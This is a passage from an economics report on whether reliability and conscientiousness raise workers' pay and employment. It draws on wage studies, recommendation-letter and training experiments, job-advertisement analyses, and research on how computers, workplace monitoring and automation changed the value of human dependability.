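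Bowles and Gintis used this result in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976) to argue that schools prepare children for their future place in the hierarchy. They also reported that, among students with similar test scores in a class of New York high-school seniors, teachers gave better grades to those whose classmates described them as punctual, dependable and persevering, and worse grades to those described as creative or independent. That would help to explain why the return to conscientiousness falls so much when education is held equal.

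Edwards measured supervisors' ratings, though, rather than pay. In Finland, the pay return to conscientiousness was lowest in the kinds of job where, according to Edwards, bosses care most about obedience. Both findings can be right, because an employer need not pay extra for a habit that most applicants have, and can dismiss the few who lack it. Edwards's data are also half a century old and come from one American city, so the difference from the Finnish results may partly reflect a change in what employers want.

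Some newer studies suggest that obedience can even lower a worker's earnings. *The Economic Value of Childhood Socio-Emotional Skills* (Del Bono, Etheridge and Garcia, 2026) followed British people born in 1970 whose teachers had assessed their behaviour as children. It separated conduct problems from attention, emotional and peer problems. Children with more conduct problems went on to earn more, work more and like their jobs better, and their schooling was not significantly different. Izadi and Tuhkuri cite a similar result by Papageorge and colleagues, who found that aggressive and rule-breaking boys did worse at school but later earned higher wages. More agreeable people also earned less in nine of the countries in the OECD survey, and low agreeableness had the highest return in Angel-Urdinola and colleagues' synthesis.

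A worker can have any of these traits and still be reliable. A boy who fights in the playground may grow up to be a punctual roofer, and Izadi and Tuhkuri suspect that an inclination to act raises earnings in such cases. Still, the results differ for two habits that the word "reliable" usually covers. Persistence may bring some extra pay, but there is little evidence that doing as one is told does.

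### Why the estimates differ

For conscientiousness alone, the main figures are these.

| Source | People | Held equal, besides age | Extra pay per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izadi and Tuhkuri | Finnish men | Cognitive skills, extraversion | 5.4 log points, annual |
| Izadi and Tuhkuri | Finnish men | The same, and years of education | 0.2 log points, annual |
| OECD | Adults in many countries | Education, literacy, family, other traits | 1.9%, hourly |
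| Vella | 52 studies | Varies | 1.6% |
| Vella | 52 studies, corrected for publication bias | Varies | 0.6% |

Education accounts for the gap between the two Finnish rows. The larger figure is the better measure of what dependability is worth over a lifetime, because it includes the pay that the trait brings through a diploma. The smaller figure is closer to what dependability is worth to a person who has already left school, although the bad-control problem may make it too low.

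The pooled studies are less clear about education than the Finnish data. Alderotti and colleagues found that studies that control for education report a partial correlation 0.025 lower, a large drop from a baseline of 0.034. The difference almost vanished when they used all 179 estimates instead of the preferred ones. Vella found that controlling for education made no difference, but studies that controlled for occupation reported a premium about 1.3 points lower. Both patterns are compatible with conscientious people earning more by getting into better jobs, though the two analyses differ on whether education or the job itself accounts for the higher pay.

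Controlling for cognitive skills changes the estimates in different directions. In Finland it halves the return to conscientiousness. In Vella's synthesis, studies that controlled for cognitive ability found a return about 1.1 points higher, perhaps because less able people in many samples compensate by being more diligent. Vella also notes that diligent people try harder on intelligence tests. Finnish conscripts could not gain an exemption by doing badly on their test of 120 multiple-choice questions, so how hard they tried depended partly on conscientiousness. Some of the pay that the Finnish equation attributes to cognitive skills may be a reward for that effort, in which case the estimate of 5.4 is too low.

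Measurement error usually hides part of a trait's effect. It also exaggerates the gap between the OECD's figures of 1.9% for conscientiousness and 9% for literacy, because the survey tested literacy but relied on people's own ratings of their conscientiousness. To check how much random error matters, Izadi and Tuhkuri predicted each man's personality score from his brother's and compared the prediction with the man's earnings. A brother's score is related to a man's true personality but not to the random errors in his own answers. The return to extraversion rose from 4.7 to 14.5 log points, while the return to conscientiousness hardly changed. With education also held equal, the return to conscientiousness fell to −7.2 log points.

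These estimates are imprecise. The method also assumes that a brother's personality has no other connection with a man's pay, which is doubtful for brothers who grew up in the same home. But the check did not reveal a large reliability premium in Finland, as it should have if random error were hiding one.

Family background may explain some of the apparent return to conscientiousness, since well-off parents may both raise more conscientious children and help them into good jobs. In Vella's synthesis, studies that held family background equal found a premium about 0.7 points lower, a reduction of nearly half the pooled figure. Izadi and Tuhkuri also compared brothers, which removes the influence of everything the brothers shared. The results were consistent with their main estimates, but there were too few brothers for a firm answer.

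Pay and work may also shape personality. The OECD surveyed personality and employment at the same time, so its figures can't show which came first. Losing a job can disrupt a person's routine, and after a year without work they may accurately rate themselves as less organised. Boyce and colleagues (2015) reported that personality changes after unemployment, but Gnambs and Stiglbauer (2019) repeated the analysis under a plan fixed in advance and found no change. The Finnish figures avoid this problem because the army tested personality long before earnings were measured. Alderotti and colleagues found no difference between studies that measured conscientiousness before earnings and those that measured both together, which makes reverse causation a smaller worry for wages than for employment.

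### Getting and keeping a job

In about half of the countries the OECD surveyed, more conscientious adults were more likely to be in work, even among people with the same education and literacy. Extraversion and emotional stability were linked to employment more consistently, at about 3 percentage points per standard deviation, close to the 4 points for literacy. The OECD's explanation is that interviewers can see energy and composure within minutes, while conscientiousness shows only on the job. Conscientiousness may do more to help people keep applying after rejections, or stay employed once hired.

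Some facets of reliability may matter more than others. People one SD higher in productiveness, meaning persistence in getting things done, were 3 percentage points more likely to have a job. More organised people were slightly less likely to have one. Responsibility, the facet that covers being someone others can count on, was not among the strongest predictors.

The link between conscientiousness and employment was about 2 percentage points stronger among adults who read at the lowest levels than among good readers. The links for extraversion and emotional stability were stronger by a similar amount. The OECD suggests that employers filling low-skilled jobs may treat these traits as signs of reliability, whereas they can judge highly literate applicants by qualifications and tests.

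A two-point rise in employment is worth more than the wage premium. Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults with low literacy have jobs. If one SD of conscientiousness puts two more of them in work, the group's total earnings rise by about 3%, compared with 1.9% from higher hourly wages. For people whose pay is at the legal minimum or set by a fixed scale, the wage gain may be close to zero, and higher employment may be the only gain.

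Reverse causation could inflate that calculation, because people with little schooling are also the most likely to have been out of work for a long time. The Finnish data don't have this problem, and they support the same result, though the effect is smaller. Between the ages of 18 and 38, men one SD more conscientious spent 0.43 fewer years (about five months) neither working nor studying. Men one SD more extraverted spent 0.12 fewer years. But the more conscientious men used the time mainly for study and ended up with no more work experience than others.

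Dependable men in their late thirties had an employment advantage of between 1 and 2 percentage points per SD, which barely changed from 2001 to 2015. Over the same years, the advantage for extraverted men grew from 0.5 to 2.5 points. At the bottom of the Finnish labour market, dependability still helped men get jobs, but by 2015 being outgoing helped more.

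## What happens when employers can see reliability, or when it is trained?

Wage regressions compare people who differ in reliability, but those people usually differ in other ways too. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning a treatment at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. Some experiments have given employers evidence about young workers, and others have trained workers to be more conscientious. Job advertisements provide further evidence about which qualities employers want and how they pay for them.

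### Letters of recommendation for summer workers

New York City's summer jobs programme gives residents aged 14 to 24 six weeks of work at the minimum wage, and for about half of them it is a first job. Heller and Kessler (2021), in *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, used the programme to study what happens when later employers can see how a young person worked. After the summers of 2016 and 2017, they picked participants at random and asked their supervisors to rate them on qualities such as reliability, communication and initiative. Software turned the good ratings into a recommendation letter and left out the bad ones. Participants with enough good ratings to fill a letter received it by email and in five paper copies.

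Heller and Kessler followed the 43,409 entries in their main sample for four years in state payroll records. In the first year, 70% of the control group had a job, and employment was 1.3 percentage points higher in the group picked for letters. Only about 40% of that group received one, because some supervisors didn't respond fully and others had too little good to say. Dividing 1.3 by 0.40 gives an effect of about 3.2 points for people who received a letter.

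The employment gap faded as the control group found work, but the earnings gap grew. Letter recipients earned about $150 more in the first year, $546 more in the fourth, and $1,349 (4.9%) more over the whole period. They found work sooner, stayed in each job slightly longer and moved into better-paid industries. Payroll records don't include hours, so the gain could come from higher hourly pay, longer hours or both.

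The letters don't seem to have prompted more applications by making young people more confident. When Heller and Kessler advertised a remote job of their own to 4,000 participants, about 8.8% of the control group applied, against 8.2% of the group picked for letters. The letters did reach the employer, since 16.5% of applications from the second group included a letter of recommendation, compared with 4.5% from the control group. In the version published in 2024, Heller and Kessler wrote more cautiously that the signals "may help employers better identify successful matches".

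Employers also seem to have read the letters. Young people whose supervisors rated them highly had higher earnings for all four years. For those with low ratings, employment rose only temporarily, and all of the rise was at the city agency that runs the programme. The ratings also predicted earnings when no employer saw them. In the control group, a rating one standard deviation higher went with $1,458 more in later earnings, even among people with similar backgrounds and work histories.

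The letters praised several qualities at once, so the experiment can't separate the value of reliability from that of enthusiasm or clear speech. It also can't show what would happen if every applicant had a letter, because Heller and Kessler sent fewer than 9,000 letters in a city with about a million people aged 15 to 24. Employers might fill jobs that they would otherwise leave vacant, or they might just hire some applicants in place of others. The letters also seem to have hurt some students. Among high-school students with below-average grades, recipients were 5.7 percentage points less likely to graduate on time, apparently because some took jobs.

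### Why beginners struggle to prove themselves

An employer who hires a beginner finds out whether that person is dependable. If other employers can see the result, they can hire the good ones without taking the same risk. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that firms therefore hire too few beginners unless the beginners can compensate them for the risk. She tested this on an online freelance marketplace by hiring 952 workers at random and posting public evaluations of them, some detailed and some brief. Both the job and the extra detail improved workers' later employment. According to Heller and Kessler's summary, inexperienced workers gained from the job and its public rating, while those with some experience gained from the more detailed review. These results cover only a couple of months of online work, where employers know almost nothing else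 about an applicant. The New York letters suggest the same problem exists in ordinary jobs, where employers can also see schools and grades.

Beginners could in theory compensate employers by working cheaply at first, as Bill Dickens suggested in his debate with Caplan, but few do. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, surveyed novice freelancers and found two likely reasons. The freelancers thought employers would take a low price as a sign of poor work, and they were unsure of their own ability.

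Employers can also learn about applicants from former employers' reference letters, but jobseekers seem to undervalue them. According to the World Bank's *Overcoming Information Asymmetry in Job Search* (2018), these letters help firms choose among applicants for low-skilled entry-level jobs and help applicants, especially women, find work. Yet few applicants use them.

Employers can also test applicants' personalities themselves, as in a 2008 study of retail stores by Autor and Scarborough that Brenčič and McGee mention. But applicants can distort their answers. In a laboratory experiment that Brenčič and McGee cite, the answers people gave when money depended on them correlated only weakly to moderately with their ordinary answers. A supervisor who has watched someone work for six weeks is harder to fool, which may be one reason the New York letters had an effect.

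### What employers ask for

Letters and ratings show how employers react to evidence of dependability, but not how often they look for it. To measure this, Brenčič and McGee collected 140,193 advertisements that employers posted on Monster.com over two weeks in the summer of 2006. They searched the text for adjectives that psychologists associate with each of the five broad personality traits.

Simply searching job advertisements for personality words greatly overstates employers' demand for those traits. "Flexible" often describes working hours, and "progressive experience" means a series of more senior jobs. Brenčič and McGee drew up a list of over 18,000 words and phrases to ignore, which cut the share of advertisements seeking conscientiousness from 53% to 20%. Searching for more adjectives raised the share to 26%. By the same method, 31% sought extraversion and 21% openness to experience.

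Demand for conscientiousness was highest in jobs where a manager can't easily check the work. These included proofreading, actuarial work, portering and housekeeping, which includes the hotel cleaner's job. In a second paper, *Demand for Personality Traits, Tasks, and Sorting*, Brenčič and McGee (2023) compared the traits and tasks mentioned in the same advertisements. Employers who mentioned routine tasks (tasks that can be written down as explicit rules) or manual tasks were more likely to ask for conscientiousness, but generally not for other traits.

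German evidence differs on this point. Wehner and colleagues (2022), whose study Brenčič and McGee describe, asked recruiters to choose between hypothetical graduates of vocational schools. The recruiters preferred conscientious candidates for analytical work but favored no particular trait for routine work. The candidates had passed an interview and a trial day at work, so the recruiters may have assumed that the unreliable ones had already dropped out.

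Job advertisements that asked for conscientious workers stayed online longer than otherwise similar ones. In any given week, employers were about 4% less likely to withdraw them, roughly the same difference as for a requirement of a two-year college degree. This suggests that at least some employers turn people down for lacking the trait, rather than putting "hard-working" in an advertisement without meaning much by it.

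Data from two weeks in 2006 can't show whether demand has since risen or fallen. A study of Dutch civil service recruitment examined 21,003 advertisements from 1980 to 2017. By the end of that period, each desirable trait appeared in at least 60% of advertisements, but Brenčič and McGee think most of that figure comes from words used in other senses. The research on pay is more careful. Izadi and Tuhkuri found that the pay return to conscientiousness stayed flat from 2001 to 2015, though demand could still have risen if the supply of conscientious workers grew as well.

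### Steady pay in place of bonuses

Brenčič and McGee found little sign that the quarter of employers who want conscientious workers offer more money for them, although the incentive model of Bowles and colleagues predicts that they would. Only 24% of the advertisements stated a wage. Among jobs with hourly pay, those that asked for conscientiousness offered 1.1% less than similar jobs and 1.9% less than other jobs at the same firm, though both gaps could be due to chance. Among salaried jobs, those that asked for it offered 2.0% more than similar jobs and 0.7% more than other jobs at the same firm.

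Brenčič and McGee propose that the trait changes the form of pay instead of its level. In their model, an employer can see what a worker produces but not how hard she tries, and it can pay a fixed wage or add a bonus for output. Her satisfaction is

fixed wage + bonus rate × output − effort² + conscience × (effort − normal effort)

The last term is positive when she does more than the normal amount and negative when she shirks. Another unit of effort brings her the bonus rate plus her conscience, and costs her twice her current effort. She therefore stops at

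effort = (bonus rate + conscience) ÷ 2

In an example with invented numbers, each unit of effort is worth €10 to a hotel, the bonus is €4 a unit, and the basic wage is the same with or without the bonus. One cleaner has a conscience of 0 and another has 8.

| | Effort, no bonus | Value to hotel | Effort, with bonus | Value to hotel after paying bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless cleaner | 0 | €0 | 2 | €12 |
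| Conscientious cleaner | 4 | €40 | 6 | €36 |

The hotel pays the careless cleaner an €8 bonus for work worth €20. It pays the conscientious cleaner €24 for two more units, also worth €20, because she also earns the bonus on the four units she would have done anyway. An employer that seeks out conscientious people therefore has less reason to offer bonuses.

The advertisements fit this prediction. Overall, 21% offered bonuses, commission or similar incentives, and those that asked for conscientiousness were 3.7 percentage points less likely to do so than similar advertisements that did not. Comparing jobs within the same firm reduced the gap to 1.6 points. Like a bonus, the prospect of promotion gives people a reason to work hard now. Overall, 16% of advertisements mentioned promotion, and those that asked for conscientiousness were 2.7 points less likely to do so.

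These are still correlations, and jobs that need conscientious people may be unsuited to bonuses for other reasons. An experiment in India, which Brenčič and McGee cite, gives more direct support. Donato and colleagues (2017) offered some maternity care providers pay linked to results. This reduced complications after birth, except among the patients of conscientious providers.

The model helps explain how employers can want dependable people yet pay them little extra. The hotel in the example benefits from the conscientious cleaner's habits, but in the model it doesn't have to share the gain with her. Steady pay may suit her, but fewer bonuses and promotions could hold down her earnings over time. Nyhus and Pons, cited by Brenčič and McGee, found that the return to conscientiousness fell as people spent longer with an employer. They suspected that firms don't need to raise conscientious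 workers' pay to keep them motivated.

### Training people to be dependable

In 2019 a company building a railway in Dakar, Senegal, let researchers try to make its workers more conscientious. Allemand, Kirchberger and colleagues (2023), in *Conscientiousness and Labor Market Returns*, recruited 386 people in low-skilled jobs, mostly manual workers, barrier attendants and security guards. Only about a fifth had finished middle school. The researchers randomly assigned half to a two-hour session on being hard-working, punctual, responsible and orderly. For the next eight weeks those workers also received a weekly phone call, lasting under a minute, that reminded them, for example, not to leave their post until a replacement had arrived.

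By May 2020, 56% of the trained group still worked for the company, compared with 46% of the control group. The difference in the share with any job was smaller and could be due to chance. Trained workers earned about $41 a month more, equal to a fifth of average earnings before the trial. When Allemand and colleagues controlled for whether people had stayed with the company, the gain fell to $29. That figure has the same weakness as comparisons that control for schooling, because staying was partly a result of the training.

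It is less clear that the workers became more reliable. Their overall score on 32 questions about their habits did not change. Four answers about goals and duties improved, but with so many questions a few would improve by luck. Most workers had rated themselves near the top of the scale at the start, which left little room for improvement. Hours and self-reported absences did not change either, though most workers came on company buses, which limited how much their punctuality could vary. The published version of the study (Allemand, Kirchberger and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, because it found that trained workers also received better performance grades.

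Other explanations are possible. The company may have found out who attended and favoured them, although the researchers did not pass on the names. But favouritism could not explain why workers who had left seem to have gained about as much as those who stayed. The pandemic may also have affected the results, since the final survey took place in its early months.

The Dakar gain is surprisingly large compared with the pooled evidence. Angel-Urdinola and colleagues pooled studies of training and found that programmes raised conscientiousness by 0.40 SD on average. If one SD brings about 1.9% more pay, as in the OECD survey, that rise would be worth about 0.8%, or €15 on a monthly wage of €2,000. The Dakar gain was about 25 times larger in percentage terms. So either the trial's result was partly luck, or the training worked mostly through something that average wage returns don't capture,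 such as which workers a supervisor keeps when a project winds down.

Other trials of broader training have had mixed results. In *Gender and Goals Matter for Youth Employment*, Cassidy, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 4,728 young people in Tanzanian cities who were not in full-time work or education. Some learned self-control and initiative, some learned self-awareness and empathy, and some learned both. Employment rose modestly among men who were already looking for work but did not rise among women, and the type of training made no difference. In a trial that Allemand and colleagues cite, soft-skills training changed neither employment nor income among young women in Jordan. Better habits may not help much where there are few jobs or where obstacles such as childcare keep people from taking them.

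### Who keeps the gain

When training makes people more productive, their employer may keep the benefit. *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training* (2023), by Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham, tested this with garment workers. According to Allemand and colleagues' summary, the training brought returns to the firm but had no effect on wages. The training covered a mixture of skills, so the result isn't specific to dependability.

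The contrast with New York fits the theory that a worker gains from a good trait only if other employers can see it. Garment workers can't easily prove their new skills to another factory. The summer workers in New York had letters they could show to any employer, and they received the earnings gain. The Dakar result is harder to explain this way, because trained workers who left did better even though they had no letter to show. How much the railway company gained is unknown. The World Bank, which helped fund the trial, has suggested that such training might shorten construction times but left the question to future research.

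## Did earlier machines lower the price of human reliability?

Office computers seem to have reduced the extra pay for persistence in routine jobs, where much of the work follows explicit rules. They had no such effect in other jobs. Machines that record what workers do may also have made trust less valuable, but the evidence for this concerns behaviour, contracts and general pay levels, not the pay gap between reliable and unreliable people. Almost none of this research measures attendance or punctuality.

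### Persistent people and persistent computers

A computer can copy figures from one form to another all night without losing concentration. *Do Computers Reduce the Value of Worker Persistence?* (Brynjolfsson, Liu and Westerman, 2022) examines whether this makes the same ability less valuable in a person. The study uses 16 years of data on 4,239 Americans from a US government survey that has followed people born in the early 1980s since they were teenagers.

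In 2013 the survey included a questionnaire on grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals. The *Grit Scale* (2023) has eight statements. Four are about effort, such as "I finish whatever I begin" and "I am a hard worker". The other four are about sticking to one aim, and people score lower on these if new ideas distract them or they often change goals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined four answers into a persistence score and calculated diligence separately. They define persistence as the ability to focus on a task for long periods, so the score probably uses the four statements about sticking to one aim. A hotel cleaner who takes up a new hobby every month could therefore get a low persistence score even if she cleans as well at the end of a shift as at the start.

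The researchers also scored occupations on how routine they are and how much they use computers, and let the premium for persistence vary with both. For routine jobs, a simplified version of the equation is:

ln(wage) = a + b × persistence + c × computer use + d × persistence × computer use + other characteristics

The extra pay for one standard deviation (SD) of persistence is b + d × computer use. Suppose b is 0.05, d is −0.02 and computer use is measured in SDs from the average. In an occupation with average computer use, a worker one SD more persistent than a colleague earns about 5% more. In an occupation one SD more computerised, she earns about 3% more. If d were zero, the premium would be the same in both occupations.

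These numbers are invented, but the signs match the findings. Persistent people earned more overall, but their advantage shrank as computer use rose in routine jobs, though not in non-routine ones. *When Do Computers Reduce the Value of Worker Persistence?* (Brynjolfsson, Liu and Westerman, 2018), an earlier draft, called this a distributional effect, in contrast to the replacement of workers that other studies had documented. Computers can change who earns more within an occupation even if everyone keeps their job.

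The same pattern could have several other explanations. Employers did not assign computers at random, and workers' personal characteristics predicted how computerised their occupations were. Heavily computerised routine jobs may be concentrated in large offices with fixed pay scales, which would leave little room to reward persistence whatever machines the office used. Employers may also have dismissed their least persistent clerks when the computers arrived, which would shrink the measured premium.

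Another weakness is that people rated their own persistence in 2013, after they had earned many of the wages in the data. Someone whose career had gone well might have been more likely to see themselves as a person who finishes things, which could inflate the premium in general. But this bias would explain the result only if it were smaller in computerised routine jobs than elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

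Even if computers did narrow the gap, persistent workers may have lost money or the others may have caught up. A program that shows a distractible clerk the next step, for example, might raise her pay without lowering a more persistent colleague's. The interaction term d can't distinguish these cases.

The result also applies to few of the jobs that low-credential workers hold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that routine occupations are mostly in the middle of the wage range and include many white-collar jobs, while manual labour is often non-routine. So the precedent is more relevant to a data-entry clerk than to a hotel cleaner. Across all jobs, the premium for persistence was larger in the later years of the survey, when computers were more widespread. The researchers suggest this is because entry-level jobs depend less on persistence than the jobs people move into later, which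 involve more independent decisions.

Other research supports the idea that endurance pays best in demanding work. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) measured endurance by how much students' performance dropped during Brazil's long college entrance exam, and compared it with their later earnings. The return to endurance was higher in high-paying occupations. The paper suggests that lapses of attention are especially damaging where one mistake ruins the whole product, as in Kremer's theory.

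The pay premium for some related traits has even grown as AI has spread. *Intellectual Tenacity at Work* (Makridis and Hickman, 2023) used data on more than 15 million Americans from 2006 to 2024 and found a rising premium in occupations that require a combination of persistence, effort, initiative, analytical thinking, innovation and independence. The rise was concentrated in occupations with above-average exposure to large language models. But the study measured job requirements rather than workers' own traits, and the combination leaves out dependability. A rising reward for initiative and innovation could easily hide a falling reward for persistence.

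### Why computers took the rule-based work

The split between routine and non-routine jobs comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which described what computers could and could not do. A computer of that period did exactly what its program specified, so it could take over a task only if a programmer could state every step in advance. An inventory clerk's work met this condition, since checking stock against a specification and calculating prices both follow fixed rules. Much other work did not, because people can't explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made this point decades earlier, writing that we know more than we can tell.

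| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, mental | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace people |
| Routine, manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace people |
| Non-routine, mental | Diagnosis, legal writing, managing others | Make people more productive |
| Non-routine, manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

Autor, Levy and Murnane studied US data on the tasks in each occupation from 1960 to 1998. Industries and occupations that adopted computers moved away from routine manual and mental work and towards non-routine mental work. Nearly half of the resulting shift in demand towards college graduates came from changes in tasks within the same occupations. For example, a secretary in 1998 did less copying and filing than one in 1970.

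Newspaper job advertisements show a similar pattern. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2018), in *New Technologies and the Labor Market*, found that between 1960 and 2000, most new information technologies appeared in advertisements that listed fewer routine tasks and more analytical ones. The Microsoft Office programs were an exception and had the opposite effects.

*Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* reports that US occupations with more routine work at the start had slower long-run growth in employment and wages, though the wage effect appeared only in the last decade of the data. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched the text of patents to job descriptions and found that labour-saving inventions lowered the earnings of exposed workers in both factories and offices. These findings concern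 the level of pay, not the gap between persistent workers and others.

Some workers' jobs disappeared. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over operators' work and sharply reduced demand for them, with tools that handle only one small task, such as filing expense reports. People who use such tools can spend the time they save on the rest of their job, so demand for their labour falls less and may even rise. Telephone exchanges needed operators at the switchboard on time for every shift, but an operator's punctuality had no value there once switching was automatic.

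Dependable people in routine jobs may also have less pay growth to look forward to. In American survey data, pay in less routine occupations keeps rising for many years with the same employer, but in highly routine ones it hardly grows after the fourth year. Meanwhile, the share of US jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, according to an analysis by the economist David Deming reported in Axios' *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021).

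Following an instruction takes both obedience and interpretation. When a manager tells a cleaner to wash the drinking glasses in the kitchen, the cleaner has to recognise a glass behind the curtain and work out what to do if the kitchen is locked. Earlier machines obeyed perfectly but could not interpret, so a manager who wanted to delegate a loosely worded job had to find a person and trust them to do it.

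AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language weaken this limit. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) explain that machine learning picks up implicit rules from patterns in data instead of following a script written in advance. Suppose a shop wants every refund request forwarded to its accounts department. A programmer in 1995 would have listed words such as "refund" and missed the customer who wrote that the kettle was useless and she wanted her money back. A clerk would have understood her, and a language model can too. Nobody has to spell out the rule, so employers can give machines many more tasks than those in the routine category of 2003.

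If the persistence premium shrank in routine jobs because computers could do those tasks tirelessly, AI could also shrink it in jobs where it has survived. This assumes an AI agent is as steady as a payroll program, which does the same thing every time.

### Machines that watch people

Machines can also lower the price of trust by making workers easier to check. Skott and Guy (2007) explain this effect in *A model of power-biased technological change* using efficiency wages, the extra pay that gives workers a reason not to slack. When new technology lets firms monitor low-skill workers more closely, slacking becomes riskier, so firms can demand more effort and pay less. Skott and Guy call this change power-biased because it takes away the bargaining power workers had when employers could not watch them closely, without making anyone's skills less useful.

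In Skott and Guy's model, closer monitoring can raise unemployment among low-skill workers. Shapiro and Stiglitz's model predicts the opposite, because a worker in it either works properly or shirks, so closer monitoring only lowers the wage and makes each worker cheaper to hire. In Skott and Guy's model, monitoring can also make people work harder. Suppose a hotel with 140 rooms to clean each day employs ten cleaners who each do 14, and software that tracks them room by room raises the pace to 17.5. The hotel then needs only eight cleaners. To keep all ten, it would need 175 occupied rooms, and the savings on cleaning are unlikely to attract that many guests.

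Guy and Skott (2005), in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality*, proposed this mechanism as one reason why earnings in the United States and similar economies became more unequal from the late 1970s. According to Skott (2023), in *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch*, the new technologies also made firms' fortunes more volatile, so owners found it harder to judge their managers, and this gave managers more power and pay. The same technologies may therefore have lowered the price of trust for cleaners while raising it for chief executives. But Skott also lists weaker unions and lower minimum wages among the causes of inequality, and these would have held down low pay even without monitoring systems. The rise in inequality is therefore weak evidence for the model.

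The model's low-skill workers are all alike, so its predictions are about their general pay and employment. As in the earlier hotel example, the reliability premium falls only if some workers need less watching than others. Better records could instead raise the premium by showing which workers are dependable.

Trucking is a good place to look for evidence because long-distance drivers work alone for days. Harsh driving wears out the truck, and employers used to have little way of detecting it. One solution was for drivers to own their trucks and pay for the damage. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, American trucking companies began to install on-board computers, the simplest of which recorded how drivers handled the vehicle, including their speed and idling time.

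Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that fewer drivers owned their trucks where on-board computers spread, and that the decline was largest on long hauls. This fits the idea that firms had used ownership to make drivers careful and no longer needed it once they could monitor the driving. Drivers who stopped being owners lost the profits but also the risks, so they weren't necessarily worse off. Baker and Hubbard didn't study whether careful drivers still earned more than careless ones.

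Besides helping firms supervise drivers, the more advanced on-board computers showed dispatchers where each truck was and let them send the driver to a nearby load. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, estimated that by 1997 these models had raised capacity utilization by 13% in the trucks that had them. The gain came mainly from better coordination, which would have made drivers who reliably collected the extra loads more valuable, even though the same computers could reduce the value of careful driving.

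Restaurants provide evidence on honesty. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied software that searches a restaurant's sales records for signs that waiting staff are stealing, for example by cancelling an item after the customer has paid cash for it. Their data covered 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed the software at different dates, so they could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting.

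Identified theft fell by 22% and total revenue rose by about 7%, a gain much larger than the value of the stolen money. The improvement came mostly from existing employees changing their behaviour, not from managers replacing them. Servers who could no longer steal safely seem to have put more effort into selling, which also increased their tips. Because the software made dishonest employees behave more honestly, a restaurant that uses it can worry less about whom it hires, and a naturally honest server would be less valuable to it. But honest servers' tips presumably rose too, and the study did not compare the pay of honest and dishonest staff.

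### What firms wanted from automation

The 2019 Annual Business Survey, which the US Census Bureau sent to more than 300,000 firms, has the closest thing to a direct question about whether unreliable workers drive employers to buy machines. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers on five technologies: AI, robots, dedicated equipment built for one task, specialised software and cloud computing. Firms could choose several reasons for using each one between 2016 and 2018.

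For every technology, the most common reason firms gave for adopting it was to improve the "quality or reliability of processes or methods". Firms that chose this reason employed between 68% and 80% of the workers at firms using the technology. Because the wording refers to processes, a firm that wanted more consistent welds and a firm that wanted to avoid absences among its welders would both have chosen it.

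Replacing labour was also a common aim, particularly for robots and AI. Weighted by employment, 66% of robot users and 54% of AI users wanted to automate tasks that workers had done, compared with 37% for dedicated equipment, 32% for specialised software and 24% for cloud computing. Most firms that were automating also said they wanted better quality or reliability. The two motives are hard to separate, because employers may have seen steadier output as one of the benefits of replacing people. A 1991 survey of American factories had similar results, with better quality ranked first among the benefits of new technology and lower labour costs second.

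Only 2% of firms used robots, but those firms employed 15.7% of American workers because large firms were much more likely to adopt them. About half of the firms without robots said that the technology did not apply to their business, while 7% cited the cost. Installing a robot often costs more than buying it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that fitting industrial robots into a production line can cost up to four times as much as the equipment, so absenteeism among welders would have to be high to justify buying one.

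Most firms reported that the technologies had not changed the number of people they employed, and those that did report a change were split on its direction. Between 30% and 40% said they now needed more skill, and hardly any said they needed less. These are managers' impressions, and they don't cover the effects on competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a firm that automates may grow by taking customers from firms that don't, and the survey would not show that automation caused the resulting job losses at those firms.

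### When low-paid labour gets more expensive

Firms that used the new technologies between 2016 and 2018 already paid higher wages in 2015 than similar firms that did not. One explanation is that employers have more reason to buy machines when workers are expensive. Another is that the firms had automated earlier and kept the better-paid staff. A minimum wage makes it easier to distinguish these explanations because it raises the cost of low-paid labour for reasons unrelated to any one firm's plans.

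Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, matched census records on American factories to customs data from 1992 to 2021. The sample had about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. The researchers counted a firm as a robot adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. Their strictest test compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ.

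A 10% higher minimum wage was associated with an increase in robot adoption equal to about 8% of the average rate, or 8.4% in the border comparison. The average rate is low, so the absolute increase is small. If 20 firms in every 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, the higher minimum wage would raise the number to between 21 and 22. The import records used to measure adoption miss robots that firms bought from American suppliers.

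Studies in other countries have similar findings. Freeman (2020) reports that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to import more robots between 2001 and 2012, especially in industries with a lot of routine work. He estimates that each robot replaced about 15 workers, yet the firms that bought robots ended up employing more people, which is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' warning about competitors. Lichtenberg describes a German study of the minimum wage introduced in 2015, which found that plants with many manual workers in simple, routine jobs were the most likely to adopt robots. In Turkey, medium-sized and large firms bought more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016, but the response across all firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

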